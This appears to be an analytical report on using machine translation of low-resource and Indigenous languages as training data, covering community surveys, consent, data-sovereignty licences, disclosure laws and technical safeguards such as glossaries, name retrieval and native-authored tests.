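Before building the NLLB-200 translation system, Meta interviewed 44 native speakers of 36 low-resource languages. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) describes video calls of about an hour and a half about how people used their languages, how they valued translation and how developers should build it. More than half of the speakers worried that their languages would become endangered without a sustained effort to use them. Many thought translation could help. An Igbo speaker said a better system would let more people write about their culture in Igbo. Another speaker valued translation out of their language, because outsiders could then read Wikipedia articles about the culture, which would encourage people to write more of them.

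These speakers did fear displacement, but they blamed films, books and social media in dominant languages, and the pressure to learn English for work. Their complaints about machine translation mostly concerned its quality. A Bhojpuri speaker found that correcting a machine translation took longer than translating the original sentence by hand.

Most of the 44 interviewees were immigrants living in the United States and Europe, and 17 worked in technology. Costa-jussà and colleagues argue that such people hear more criticism of technology than their relatives at home and may take a more balanced view of it. That may be true, but the interviews were video calls, which people without a good internet connection could not have joined. One interviewee, a Tigrinya speaker, said that less than 20% of Ethiopia was online. The interviewers worked for the company that was about to build the system.

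*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager et al., 2023) reports a survey of 22 Indigenous activists, teachers and community leaders from the Americas, including speakers of Quechua, Maya, Mixe and Zapotec. Seventeen said that their community did not restrict sharing its language with outsiders, and a strong majority thought a translation system would be useful. Fifteen named everyday talk as a good subject for machine translation, and fourteen named culture and traditions. When asked which subjects would do damage, most could not think of any, but the next most common answer was religion, especially ceremonies and sacred songs.

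They disagreed more about who should own the sentence pairs used to train translation systems. About 29% of the answers favoured the community, 21% the speakers who had made the translations and 17% the research group, which leaves about a third for unrestricted public data. These percentages fit 34 answers better than 22 people, so some participants probably chose more than one option. One participant distrusted academic institutions because they held recordings that the community could not access.

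*What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?* (Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, with 861 responses, 811 of them valid, from speakers of 70 of Indonesia's more than 700 regional languages. Asked which kinds of translation mattered for their needs, 72% chose translation from their regional language into Indonesian, and 43% chose translation from it into a foreign language. Only 4% wanted foreign languages translated into their own, which is the direction in which developers mostly translate.

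The sample explains some of this. The researchers recruited online through teachers, universities, journalists and language groups, and 83% of the respondents had a degree. Most could presumably read Indonesian, so they had little need for a translation into Javanese or Bugis. A farmer who speaks only a regional language might well want one.

Al Kautsar and colleagues also asked people whether it would bother them if researchers collected their public social media posts to develop technology for their regional language, and 89% said it would not. This is good evidence that many speakers accept the use of public text to benefit their own language. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a company translating the same posts into English to improve an English model, because they were not asked about that use. Only 25% thought that existing AI adequately protected their personal data.

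### Whom the samples leave out

All three studies reached people who were online and willing to discuss technology. They had little chance of reaching elders who speak only the minority language and who may know the most about ceremonies and old terms. Only 17 of the valid Indonesian responses came from speakers of moribund languages, those closest to dying out. These speakers were much less interested in most language technology than the other respondents. An Indonesian official told the researchers about the Beilel community, which has turned down government offers to revive its language. Only five pairs of siblings still partly understand it, and they no longer see a use for it.

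Other studies of opinion contain even less about these speakers. *Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Reiter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 79,286 social media posts in which AI developers, professional translators, language learners and translation companies discussed machine translation. The translators were the most critical group and the companies the most positive, but the study did not treat speakers of minority languages as a separate group. *Advancing Uto-Aztecan Language Technologies* (2025), a paper on Comanche, bases its community feedback section on an interview with one man of Comanche and Rarámuri descent, who had learned neither language from his family.

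None of these studies reports asking speakers whether a developer may translate their writing into English to train a language model. The question may have seemed remote to Meta's interviewees in 2022, before ChatGPT, but it is practical now. A useful survey would show people a page in their language beside its machine translation, explain who would profit from the model, and then ask whether they would allow this use. Until someone runs such a survey, any claim that communities welcome or reject the practice is a guess.

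### Translating widely, asking first and keeping some things out

Some people quoted in these studies and in recent reporting think developers should translate as much as possible, because otherwise models will leave out most of the world. One of Mager and colleagues' participants wrote that nobody had the right to restrict the spread of the language. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher at Queen's University in Canada, says in Up Here's *Safe Mode* (2026) that models favour Western sources partly because so much Indigenous knowledge is passed on by word of mouth. If so, keeping the written knowledge out of training would make the imbalance worse.

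Sherbert also describes a problem that more text would not solve. Someone who asks for an Algonquin story may get a similar Cree one without being told which nation it came from. The speaker who wanted outsiders to read about their culture on Wikipedia imagined readers who could see whose culture it was. A model trained on an English column with the source removed may give users the story without that information.

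A second position is that developers should ask communities first. Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab, a company in Nunavik that makes Inuktitut tools, complains that communities had no choice about whether their language went into ChatGPT (Baker, 2026, *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*). This objection holds even if the translation is perfect, because it concerns who decides and who profits. *Translation and data ethics* (2026) notes that some communities do not want outside companies to turn their data into a commodity. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026), which extracts Hausa and Fongbe text from commercial models, acknowledges that developers often trained those models without communities' explicit consent.

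Asking speakers for consent is feasible when they contribute data directly. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) describes a platform where contributors explicitly agree to uses that include model training and open distribution, and can later withdraw their consent. But withdrawing consent does not remove copies of openly available data that others have already downloaded.

The third position is that some knowledge should stay out of training altogether. Mager and colleagues' participants named healers' songs and anything ceremonial, and some worried about community assemblies, where using the language keeps decisions private. The greatest harm to a secret song comes from an accurate translation, whereas elsewhere in this subject the worry is that translation loses details, such as the difference between uncles in the boat story. A page on the open web may still be private in practice if only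 a few thousand people can read it, and translating it into English removes that protection.

Under this position, developers would have little text to exclude, since ceremonial text must be a tiny part of any corpus, but finding it is difficult. A developer who cannot read the language will not recognise a healer's song, and a classifier would need examples of the material that the community wants to keep out. Mager and colleagues mention labels that communities can attach to material to state who may use it and how, but a label helps only if it stays attached when someone copies the text.

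### Principles and licences

Data sovereignty is a community's authority over how others collect and use data about it, including its language. The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, are the best-known statement of what this requires. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles were a response to the movement for open scientific data, which had concentrated on making data easy to find and reuse and said little about the people the data described.

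Under CARE, a developer who wanted to translate Northern Sámi pages into English would first need agreement from a Sámi body with authority over the pages. The developer would also have to show how Sámi speakers would benefit. A better English model might not count, unless they used it or shared in the income. A community could approve translation for newspapers and refuse it for songs. But the CARE principles are not law, and they bind a developer only if a funder, archive or contract requires them.

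Licences go further because they attach conditions to a particular dataset. Three have become models for others. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wrote the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori concept of guardianship. African lawyers and researchers created the Nwulite Obodo licence, whose name is Igbo for raising up the community. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) draws on both in its licence for recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language.

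| Licence | Who decides | Whom it favours | What others must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga | Te Hiku Media, as guardian and not owner | Projects that benefit Māori | Get approval, respect Māori values, keep to the speakers' consent and return benefits to Māori |
| Nwulite Obodo | The people who release the dataset | Users in Africa and other developing countries | Agree on a benefit for the community, in money or in kind |
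| Esethu | The dataset's curators and their data partner | Researchers anywhere, and African companies, which pay no fee | Buy a commercial licence, whose proceeds must pay for more data |

Esethu is fairly clear on translation, though Rajab and colleagues do not discuss it. Its research terms are a standard Creative Commons licence (BY-NC-SA 4.0), which treats a translation as an adaptation of the original. A university could therefore translate isiXhosa transcripts into English but could share the English only on the same non-commercial terms. An American company could not avoid the fee by training on the translation. Under Kaitiakitanga, a developer would have to ask Te Hiku, which could agree to a Māori speech tool and refuse an English training set made from the same recordings.

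Rajab and colleagues' first dataset shows how limited such protection can be. It contains ten hours of recordings of eight people reading articles from a government magazine. The licence covers the recordings, but the articles were already public in several languages, so a developer who wanted the text could take it from the magazine. The definition of an African company is also broad. It covers any company registered and headquartered in an African country, which seems to include a foreign-owned company based in Johannesburg.

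The business model is less certain still. Rajab and colleagues project that licence fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume monthly income that starts at 1% of the original cost and grows by 20% a quarter. At the original cost per hour, that would buy

0.3 + 0.36 + 0.43 + 0.52 ≈ 1.6 hours

over the four quarters. Reaching 893 hours would take far more income or far cheaper recording. The idea of spending the fees on new data may still be sound, but the projection is no evidence that it works.

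None of the three licences appears to have come before a court. The best-known dispute concerned audio that may never have been under a licence. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recognition system, on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio, and in early 2023 Te Hiku's staff objected publicly that they did not know where it had come from. Without knowing the source, they could hardly show that OpenAI had broken anyone's licence terms.

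### Work that communities lead

A community can also decide what it wants to build before anyone collects the data. In July 2026, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI), which promotes a multilingual internet, released a framework for this. CODI's *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI* (2026) describes how communities can assess their language's position, work out what data each kind of tool needs, and protect their ownership and consent throughout. A "minimum viable dataset" (MVD) is the least data that would be enough for the purpose. In April 2026, Vergnolle (2026), in *Finalizing the MVD Framework*, sent the working group an AI tool's summary of the draft, which described an index of how ready a language is for AI and a linked plan of the data needed for each capability.

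CODI found that "translation is not representation", which fits the evidence from translated benchmarks. A community using the framework could decide to build a translation tool and release nothing for general model training, but developers would not have to respect that choice. CODI has not yet turned the framework into a practical toolkit, so how well it protects communities is unknown.

Two Inuktitut translation projects differed in who controlled the data. Microsoft worked with the government of Nunavut to add Inuktitut and Inuinnaqtun to its translation app. According to Up Here, Microsoft trained the system on many public documents, and the government hired Inuktitut speakers to check the results. The app made it easier to communicate in health care and at work, but northern AI developers objected that the government had handed its data to a large technology company. Heritage Lab instead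 built its own Inuktitut translation tool with community members.

The first project is also under some community control, since most people in Nunavut are Inuit and they elect the government that made the agreement. The second is run by a company, Heritage Lab, and Mehdi has a commercial reason to criticise ChatGPT. For translation into English, what matters is the terms on which each company holds the text, such as whether Microsoft may use the documents for other models and whether a community can take its material back from Heritage Lab.

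Caroline and Michael Running Wolf lead the First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR) project at Simon Fraser University in Canada. It works with four peoples: the Gwich'in, the Kwakwaka'wakw, the Makah and the Yawanawá of the Brazilian Amazon. According to SFU News' *FLAIR project at SFU harnesses AI to revive Indigenous languages* (2026), community members and Indigenous language experts first lead the writing of a curriculum. The community then curates recordings with matching text, which the researchers use to train speech recognition. None of these steps requires translating the material into English training text, so the project can help its learners without settling whether anyone else may translate their material.

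The First Nation of Na-Cho Nyäk Dun, in Yukon, has even tighter control. Its dialect of Northern Tutchone has six fluent speakers. *Up Here* describes a plan to have AI propose words for English terms that the language lacks, with Elders checking every proposal. This is translation out of English, and the Elders can check all of it because the list of words is short. Six Elders could not check a corpus, so a community that wants the same veto over translations into English would have to accept or reject whole collections rather than individual sentences.

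### Crawlers and disclosure law

Licences do not stop web crawlers from collecting a community's text. Common Crawl's software collects public pages unless a site's settings disallow it. A community can charge for its own dataset, but a developer may still use its radio station's website without paying. Projects with careful consent procedures can have the same problem. *Oral to Web* (2026), on the small languages of Bangladesh, describes community meetings and informed consent from every speaker, but the recordings and text are on a publicly accessible government platform, and the right to withdraw them remains unresolved.

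Speakers cannot object to a use they do not know about, so disclosure rules matter. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers who put a new general-purpose model on the market there, including an openly released one, to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027, and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. Under the Commission's template, developers list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, so a village newspaper in Faroese could easily go unlisted.

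California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and also requires developers to summarize the data they train on, including whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified it. Translation seems to count as a modification, but a developer could probably comply with one sentence that doesn't list the languages. Both laws apply to people who release models or AI systems, so publishing a dataset of translations does not by itself make anyone subject to them. FineTranslations provides more than either law requires, because Hugging Face kept the originals and their page references.

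Neither law requires a community's consent. Copyright gives individual authors some control, and in the EU they can opt their work out of commercial text mining. But it works poorly for traditional material, because an old song with no known author usually has no copyright owner to object. Mager and colleagues write that Indigenous ideas of shared ownership can conflict with national law, and they recommend agreeing on ownership before a project begins.

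### Who speaks for a language, and what refusal costs

Some communities have no central authority that can give consent on their behalf. *Hybrid Neural-LLM Pipeline for Morphological Glossing in Endangered Language Documentation* (2026), which concerns a variety of Tuvan, points out that Tuvan speakers live in several countries under different political conditions. The researchers had informed consent for their data but do not claim that the whole community agreed, and they withhold the raw recordings and text. In Mager and colleagues' survey, most participants wanted community members involved in research, but only one thought that a community body had to give permission.

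Consent is still worth seeking when speakers disagree, but developers should be wary of treating one organisation's signature as everybody's agreement, or one activist's refusal as everybody's objection. If an archive has a clear owner, such as a newspaper or a broadcaster, developers can ask the owner for permission. They can't ask all the strangers who wrote half a million web pages, so an opt-out that is easy to find may be the most that anyone can offer. Chair (2026) argues in *Reframing Impact Linguistic Diversity* that the groups that have worked on language data for years are the best placed to govern it, but now risk being excluded from global decisions. These groups could help to run an opt-out.

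Refusing to release data also has disadvantages, mostly for the speakers. Rajab and colleagues mention a Namibian project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations but never released them, because the researchers could not find a licence that would benefit the people who had made them. That protected the contributors from exploitation, but it also kept a rare parallel corpus from anyone who wanted to build a better translator. Al Kautsar and colleagues found the same shortage of data in Indonesia, where the four million speakers of Bugis strongly supported language technology but had less than 10 megabytes of training text.

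Mehdi blames ChatGPT's "gibberish" in Inuktitut on data taken without consent. The lack of consent may be wrong in itself, but the gibberish more likely comes from having too little good Inuktitut text. If communities withhold their best writing, developers will still have the bad machine translations that fill some small Wikipedias, and models will learn from those. The effect on a translation system depends on what a community withholds. Such a system needs a great many ordinary sentences, so losing the newspaper archive would harm it a great deal, though losing the healers' songs would make very little difference.

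## Technical safeguards and the evidence for them

Translation can lose some of a text's content even when the developer has consent to translate it. Developers can limit this loss at several points, from the translation itself to the last tests before release. Most of the methods below have some supporting evidence, but it usually shows only that translations improved, not that a model trained on them gives more correct information about the people who wrote the originals.

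### Glossaries

Translation systems for small languages often confuse words of the same kind. *Alligators All Around* (Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence in Twi, a language of Ghana, about wanting to be a dog for a day, which was translated into English with "crocodile" in place of "dog". The systems in the study learned from separate text in each language, without human translations. Because animal names appear in similar sentences, a system can learn that a word names an animal without learning which one.

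To correct this, Nielsen and colleagues had a small specialist system translate each sentence. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the translation and a whole glossary of 4,000 entries, and asked it to fix the errors. Human translators had made the glossary by translating common English words and short phrases. The researchers tested the method in 122 languages, translating both to and from English. The table below shows the results for translation into English. Its first two columns cover a chosen list of animals, colours, numbers, days and months.

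| Languages | Right word | Wrong word of the same kind | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 122, before correction | 59.4% | 3.8% | 52.4 |
| All 122, after correction | 62.4% | 2.8% | 53.2 |
| Worst-affected fifth, before | 49.6% | 8.3% | 45.3 |
| Worst-affected fifth, after | 57.0% | 4.8% | 46.3 |

Giving Gemini only the entries that matched words in the sentence worked less well, and lowered chrF to 43.7 in the worst-affected languages. One likely reason is that an exact search would miss inflected forms. In Udmurt, a language of Russia, the word for April is *oshtolez'*, but "in April" uses *oshtoleze*.

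At ten tokens an entry, the whole glossary comes to 40,000 tokens, nearly eighty times the length of the longest chunk in FineTranslations. Supplying it all takes a lot of computation, although software can reduce this by processing the glossary once and reusing the result.

The glossary's larger limit for cultural content is that it starts from English words. It can prevent the lion in a folk tale from being mistranslated as an alligator, but it is unlikely to have an entry for *eahki*, the Northern Sámi word for a father's elder brother. Speakers could write a glossary that starts from their own words for kin, dishes and rites. The same correction method should work with such a glossary, but Nielsen and colleagues did not test this.

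Better training data for translation systems has a similar limit. For *SMOL*, Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) paid professionals to translate English sentences and documents into 115 languages. Training Gemini 2.0 Flash on these translations and the glossary raised its scores for translation out of English by about four chrF points. Training it to translate into English made it worse in every language pair. All the languages shared the same English sentences, so the model saw each one about 115 times per pass and memorised them. The researchers also acknowledge that their English sources lack culturally specific subjects. Texts first written in the small languages would probably help with both problems, since each text would have its own English translation.

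### Looking up names

There are too many names for any glossary to list. The Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden*, which a word-for-word translation turns into "The Young Holden". *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks names up in Wikidata, a free database of names for millions of things in many languages.

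The system represents the sentence as a list of numbers, or vector, t, and does the same for each Wikidata entry's name and description, e. It then scores the entry by

e · t / (‖e‖ ‖t‖),

which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. It attaches the names from the top three entries, in both languages, to the sentence before translating it.

The researchers tested this on about 5,000 English questions for each of ten target languages, choosing names that differ between languages. The NLLB-200 translation system got 17.9% of the names right without retrieval and 41.1% with it, while GPT-4 got 25.3%. The test somewhat favours retrieval, because the human translators who wrote the reference answers could see the Wikidata names as hints. The right entry was among the top three retrieved 92% of the time, so many of the remaining errors occurred because the system didn't use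 a name it had been given. *Enhancing Entity Aware Machine Translation with Multi-task Learning* (2025) describes a later competition on the same problem, whose test sets were also based on Wikidata.

Conia and colleagues tested only translation out of English, and they left out anything without an English name in Wikidata. That omission is serious for translation into English, because retrieval is most needed for items such as a local saint or dish with no English entry. Retrieval should work better for names that are well known locally and have an entry. It would automate the Wikipedia lookups that the professional translators of the Basque quiz did by hand, but nobody has measured how much closer it would bring NLLB's translations to theirs.

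### Keeping the word and explaining it

When English has no equivalent, a translator can keep the original word and add a short explanation, as in "my *eahki*, my father's elder brother". Translation scholars call the added explanation explicitation. *PETra* (2025), a collection of examples, defines cultural explicitation as text that spells out background knowledge the original left implicit, such as "5 degrees C" for "5 degrees". Because the translator also keeps the original word, a model can learn both the word and its meaning from one English sentence. This counters flattening, which a glossary that translates *eahki* as "uncle" would reinforce.

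A system asked to explain a local term may invent the explanation. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) reports a language model that translated "Al's was around the corner" into Italian as "Al's shop was around the corner", as a good human translator might. Software has trouble telling such additions from small fabrications. Only three of the 59 passages that a detector had wrongly flagged as invented were explanations of this kind, so they seem to be rare when nobody asks for them. A developer who asked for an explanation of every local term would get many more, including guesses like the note on *sujani* in the mistranslated Ho recipe.

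A false definition could mislead a model more than a vague word would, so speakers of the language should write the explanations where possible. None of this work trained a model on explained loanwords, so the method is still only a proposal for training data.

### Prompts with cultural guidance

A developer can also tell the translating model what kind of translation to produce. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* compares a faithful prompt, designed to convey the source's meaning without paraphrase, with a reader-friendly prompt, designed to produce text that reads naturally to its new audience. With GPT-4o, the reader-friendly prompt raised naturalness by 0.33 on a seven-point scale and lowered fidelity by 0.16. The faithful prompt raised fidelity by 0.09 and lowered naturalness by the same amount. The faithful prompt is the better choice for training text, though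 it improves fidelity only slightly because models already tend to translate faithfully by default.

The most careful test of cultural guidance with human raters used office emails. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) had GPT-4.5 translate into Japanese five emails from an American employee to a supervisor. Each email had a delicate purpose, such as refusing an invitation or asking for more time. Fifty native Japanese speakers rated the translations from 1 to 7.

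| Prompt | Appropriateness of tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Translate only | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Adds that the reader is a Japanese supervisor | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Also explains Japanese business etiquette | 5.83 | 5.64 |

Both guided prompts improved the tone by more than chance would explain, but only the fullest prompt clearly increased willingness to comply. The difference between the two guided prompts could be due to chance. The plain prompt kept the supervisor's first name and added a polite suffix, while the fullest prompt produced a surname and sometimes a job title.

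This kind of guidance helps an email succeed, but it could damage a training text. In the email asking for a deadline extension, the writer explained that a colleague's dashboard was out of date. The translation made with the fullest prompt added a phrase about "my failure to check properly", which is polite in Japanese but absent from the original. Adapting a Sámi memoir to American readers in the same way would make the family sound more American. People translating training data need to instruct the model to keep what is foreign to the reader.

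Joshi and colleagues tested guidance closer to this in their recipe study. The prompt with background information raised the score of Mistral's output from 1 to 4 or more on a five-point scale in some cases. That prompt also included sample translations, which may account for most of the improvement.

Tenzer and colleagues expect a brief cultural cue to work only where the model has already learned a lot about the culture. Translating small languages would require detailed instructions or a better model. Writing instructions and sample translations is manageable for ten languages but would be a large job for the roughly 500 in FineTranslations.

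### Choosing and labelling the training text

Keeping the originals beside the translations requires little more than storage, while training on both requires more computing. Huang and colleagues found that training on both improved translation, but they did not test cultural knowledge.

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane (2026) combined several of these choices in a Tamil model. In *Agaram 2.5B*, they report training it from scratch on 50 billion tokens, of which 58% were Tamil and another 2% were parallel text, some of it from FineTranslations. They had 8.8 billion tokens of text machine-translated into Tamil script but used only about 1.5 billion, because translated instruction data had made their previous model worse. Instead, they repeated native text, up to four times for the best sources.

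Limiting translated text works only if there is native text to replace it. Many Tamil speakers type their language in Latin letters, often mixed with English. The model was trained on about 1.35 billion tokens of such text, but people had written only about 20 million of them. Kumaresan and colleagues trained only one model of this size, did not train a version without the limit for comparison, and describe the model's factual knowledge as an open problem. Agaram therefore shows that a small team can afford these choices (two models cost about $13,900), but it does not show that the choices preserved cultural knowledge.

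The team's most transferable lesson is to have a fluent reader check a sample of what each filter removes. When the team read 41 passages that one rule had rejected as damaged, 37 were usable Tamil. Another filter flagged 29% of a collection of classical texts as garbled because it had learned what words look like from the modern web. Checking a sample takes a few hours and could prevent a filter from discarding a whole kind of writing.

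Developers can limit translated text only if they can identify it. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) looked for it in the Yiddish part of mC4 by finding web addresses that seemed to belong to sites with many automatically generated language versions. At least 29.8% of the documents appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew. Labeling suspected translations would let developers exclude them or give them less weight.

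Software can also label text as translated or native based on its style. Kunz notes that simple classifiers can do this reliably and can even identify the source language. But classifiers must learn from text known to be native, which is hard to find in a language like Greenlandic, and better translations will probably be harder to detect. Labelling does not itself preserve cultural content, and no published experiment shows that it increases a model's cultural knowledge.

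Wang and colleagues' Indonesian experiment provides better, though not conclusive, support for reserving a share of native text. Velasco and Roque recommend training on translations first and native text afterwards. When a developer can pay for only a little native annotation, they suggest using translated examples for tasks such as sentiment and saving the native ones for tasks that depend more on culture, such as detecting toxic language. Both groups worked with text translated from English, so their results do not show how much native text an English model would need.

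### Instruction data that starts closer to home

*The Art of Asking* tests whether rewriting translated prompts makes a better model. The researchers translated samples of 10,000 English prompts from real users into twelve European languages, including Basque and Welsh. Gemma 3 27B rewrote the translations to sound natural, then rewrote the results either to fit local culture or to make the task harder. It also answered every version. The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on each version and tested them on the local exam questions in INCLUDE, on Global MMLU and on mathematics.

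| Prompts used in training | INCLUDE | Global MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 47.0% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Made natural | 46.9% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| Made natural, then local | 50.8% | 57.9% | 66.0% |
| Made natural, then harder | 51.2% | 54.5% | 65.1% |

Local prompts raised the INCLUDE score by nearly four points, but harder prompts, which were not designed to add local content, raised it slightly more. Local prompts also raised the mathematics score by almost ten points, so much of their benefit seems to be general. On Global MMLU, local prompts helped more with culturally sensitive questions (7%) than with the rest (2%), but those questions are mostly about the West, so the gain is weak evidence of knowledge about Basque or Welsh life.

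Rewriting 10,000 prompts per language is inexpensive, and the gains are large relative to the cost. But rewriting cannot add customs that the rewriting model doesn't know, and the researchers do not expect it to work for languages that existing models barely support.

Instructions based on native writing avoid that limit, but people have to write or check them. *The Art of Asking* cites 2024 work by Pinzhen Chen and colleagues, which found that native data could produce better models than translated data, especially on tests written in the language itself. Kunz reports that tuning on translated data weakens a model's preference for idiomatic language. The Agaram team planned to include human-written Tamil examples from an existing dataset but released the model without them. For English models, a developer could turn the eastern Indian recipes into questions and answers checked by the cooks,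 but this remains a proposal.

### Tests and review before release

A developer can use a test written by native speakers to find out what cultural knowledge a model has lost before releasing it, though the test cannot restore that knowledge. The test needs to be fairly large, because a small one would miss all but severe losses. If a model gets about half the questions right, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way on a 100-question test and about three on a 1,000-question test.

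After finalizing the training data, Kumaresan and colleagues had a native speaker write test prompts, so none of the prompts could have leaked into the data. On 100 of these prompts, another language model rated the released version of their model clearly better than an earlier one. They also opened the earlier version to the public for four days. In the first two days, 45% of visitors' messages were in Tamil typed in Latin letters and 13% were in Tamil script, so a test in Tamil script alone would have missed the most common way people wrote to the model. The team then rebuilt the chat training to address the failures they saw.

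Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, reviews more than 50 papers and recommends that developers report whether test items are native or translated, how they were translated, and which communities checked them. He also wants native speakers to review a model's answers and researchers to record where those speakers disagree. The proposals are sensible, but the review does not test whether following them leads to better models.

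### One word through the safeguards

Models repeatedly mistranslated *jhingi* (ridge gourd) as prawns, and this error shows how the safeguards differ. Suppose a cook in eastern India writes that she fries *jhingi* with mustard seeds, and a system translates this into English as "I fry the prawns with mustard seeds". The last column of the table gives the kind of evidence for each method, which doesn't concern this word specifically.

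| Safeguard | What happens to *jhingi* | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Glossary written by speakers | It becomes "ridge gourd", and the local name disappears | Translation quality in both directions, with a glossary based on English words |
| Looking up names | It becomes "ridge gourd" if the database lists the local name | Translation quality, out of English |
| Word kept and explained | "*Jhingi* (ridge gourd)" keeps both the name and the meaning | No trained model |
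| Cultural guidance in the prompt | The system may get it right, if the model knows the word | Translation quality, in both directions |
| Original kept and used in training | The model also sees *jhingi* in the cook's own sentence | Translation by a trained model |
| Label for machine translation | The prawns stay, but a developer can find the page and redo it | No trained model |
| Share of native text | Other cooks' pages may show that it is a vegetable | A trained model's cultural knowledge, out of English |
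| Rewritten instructions | A prompt about courgettes might become one about *jhingi* | A trained model's exam scores, out of English |
| Native-authored test | A question about *jhingi* reveals the error | Differences between finished models |

Only two safeguards, native text and rewritten instructions, have been tested for their effect on a trained model's cultural knowledge, and both tests used text translated from English. The rewritten instructions also improved performance in mathematics, so their results are weaker evidence about culture.

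Translation errors take less work to correct before the model is trained. One speaker can add *jhingi* to a glossary in a minute, and the system can then use the entry in every recipe it translates. If a test reveals the error only after training, the developer has to find the affected pages, translate them again and retrain the model.
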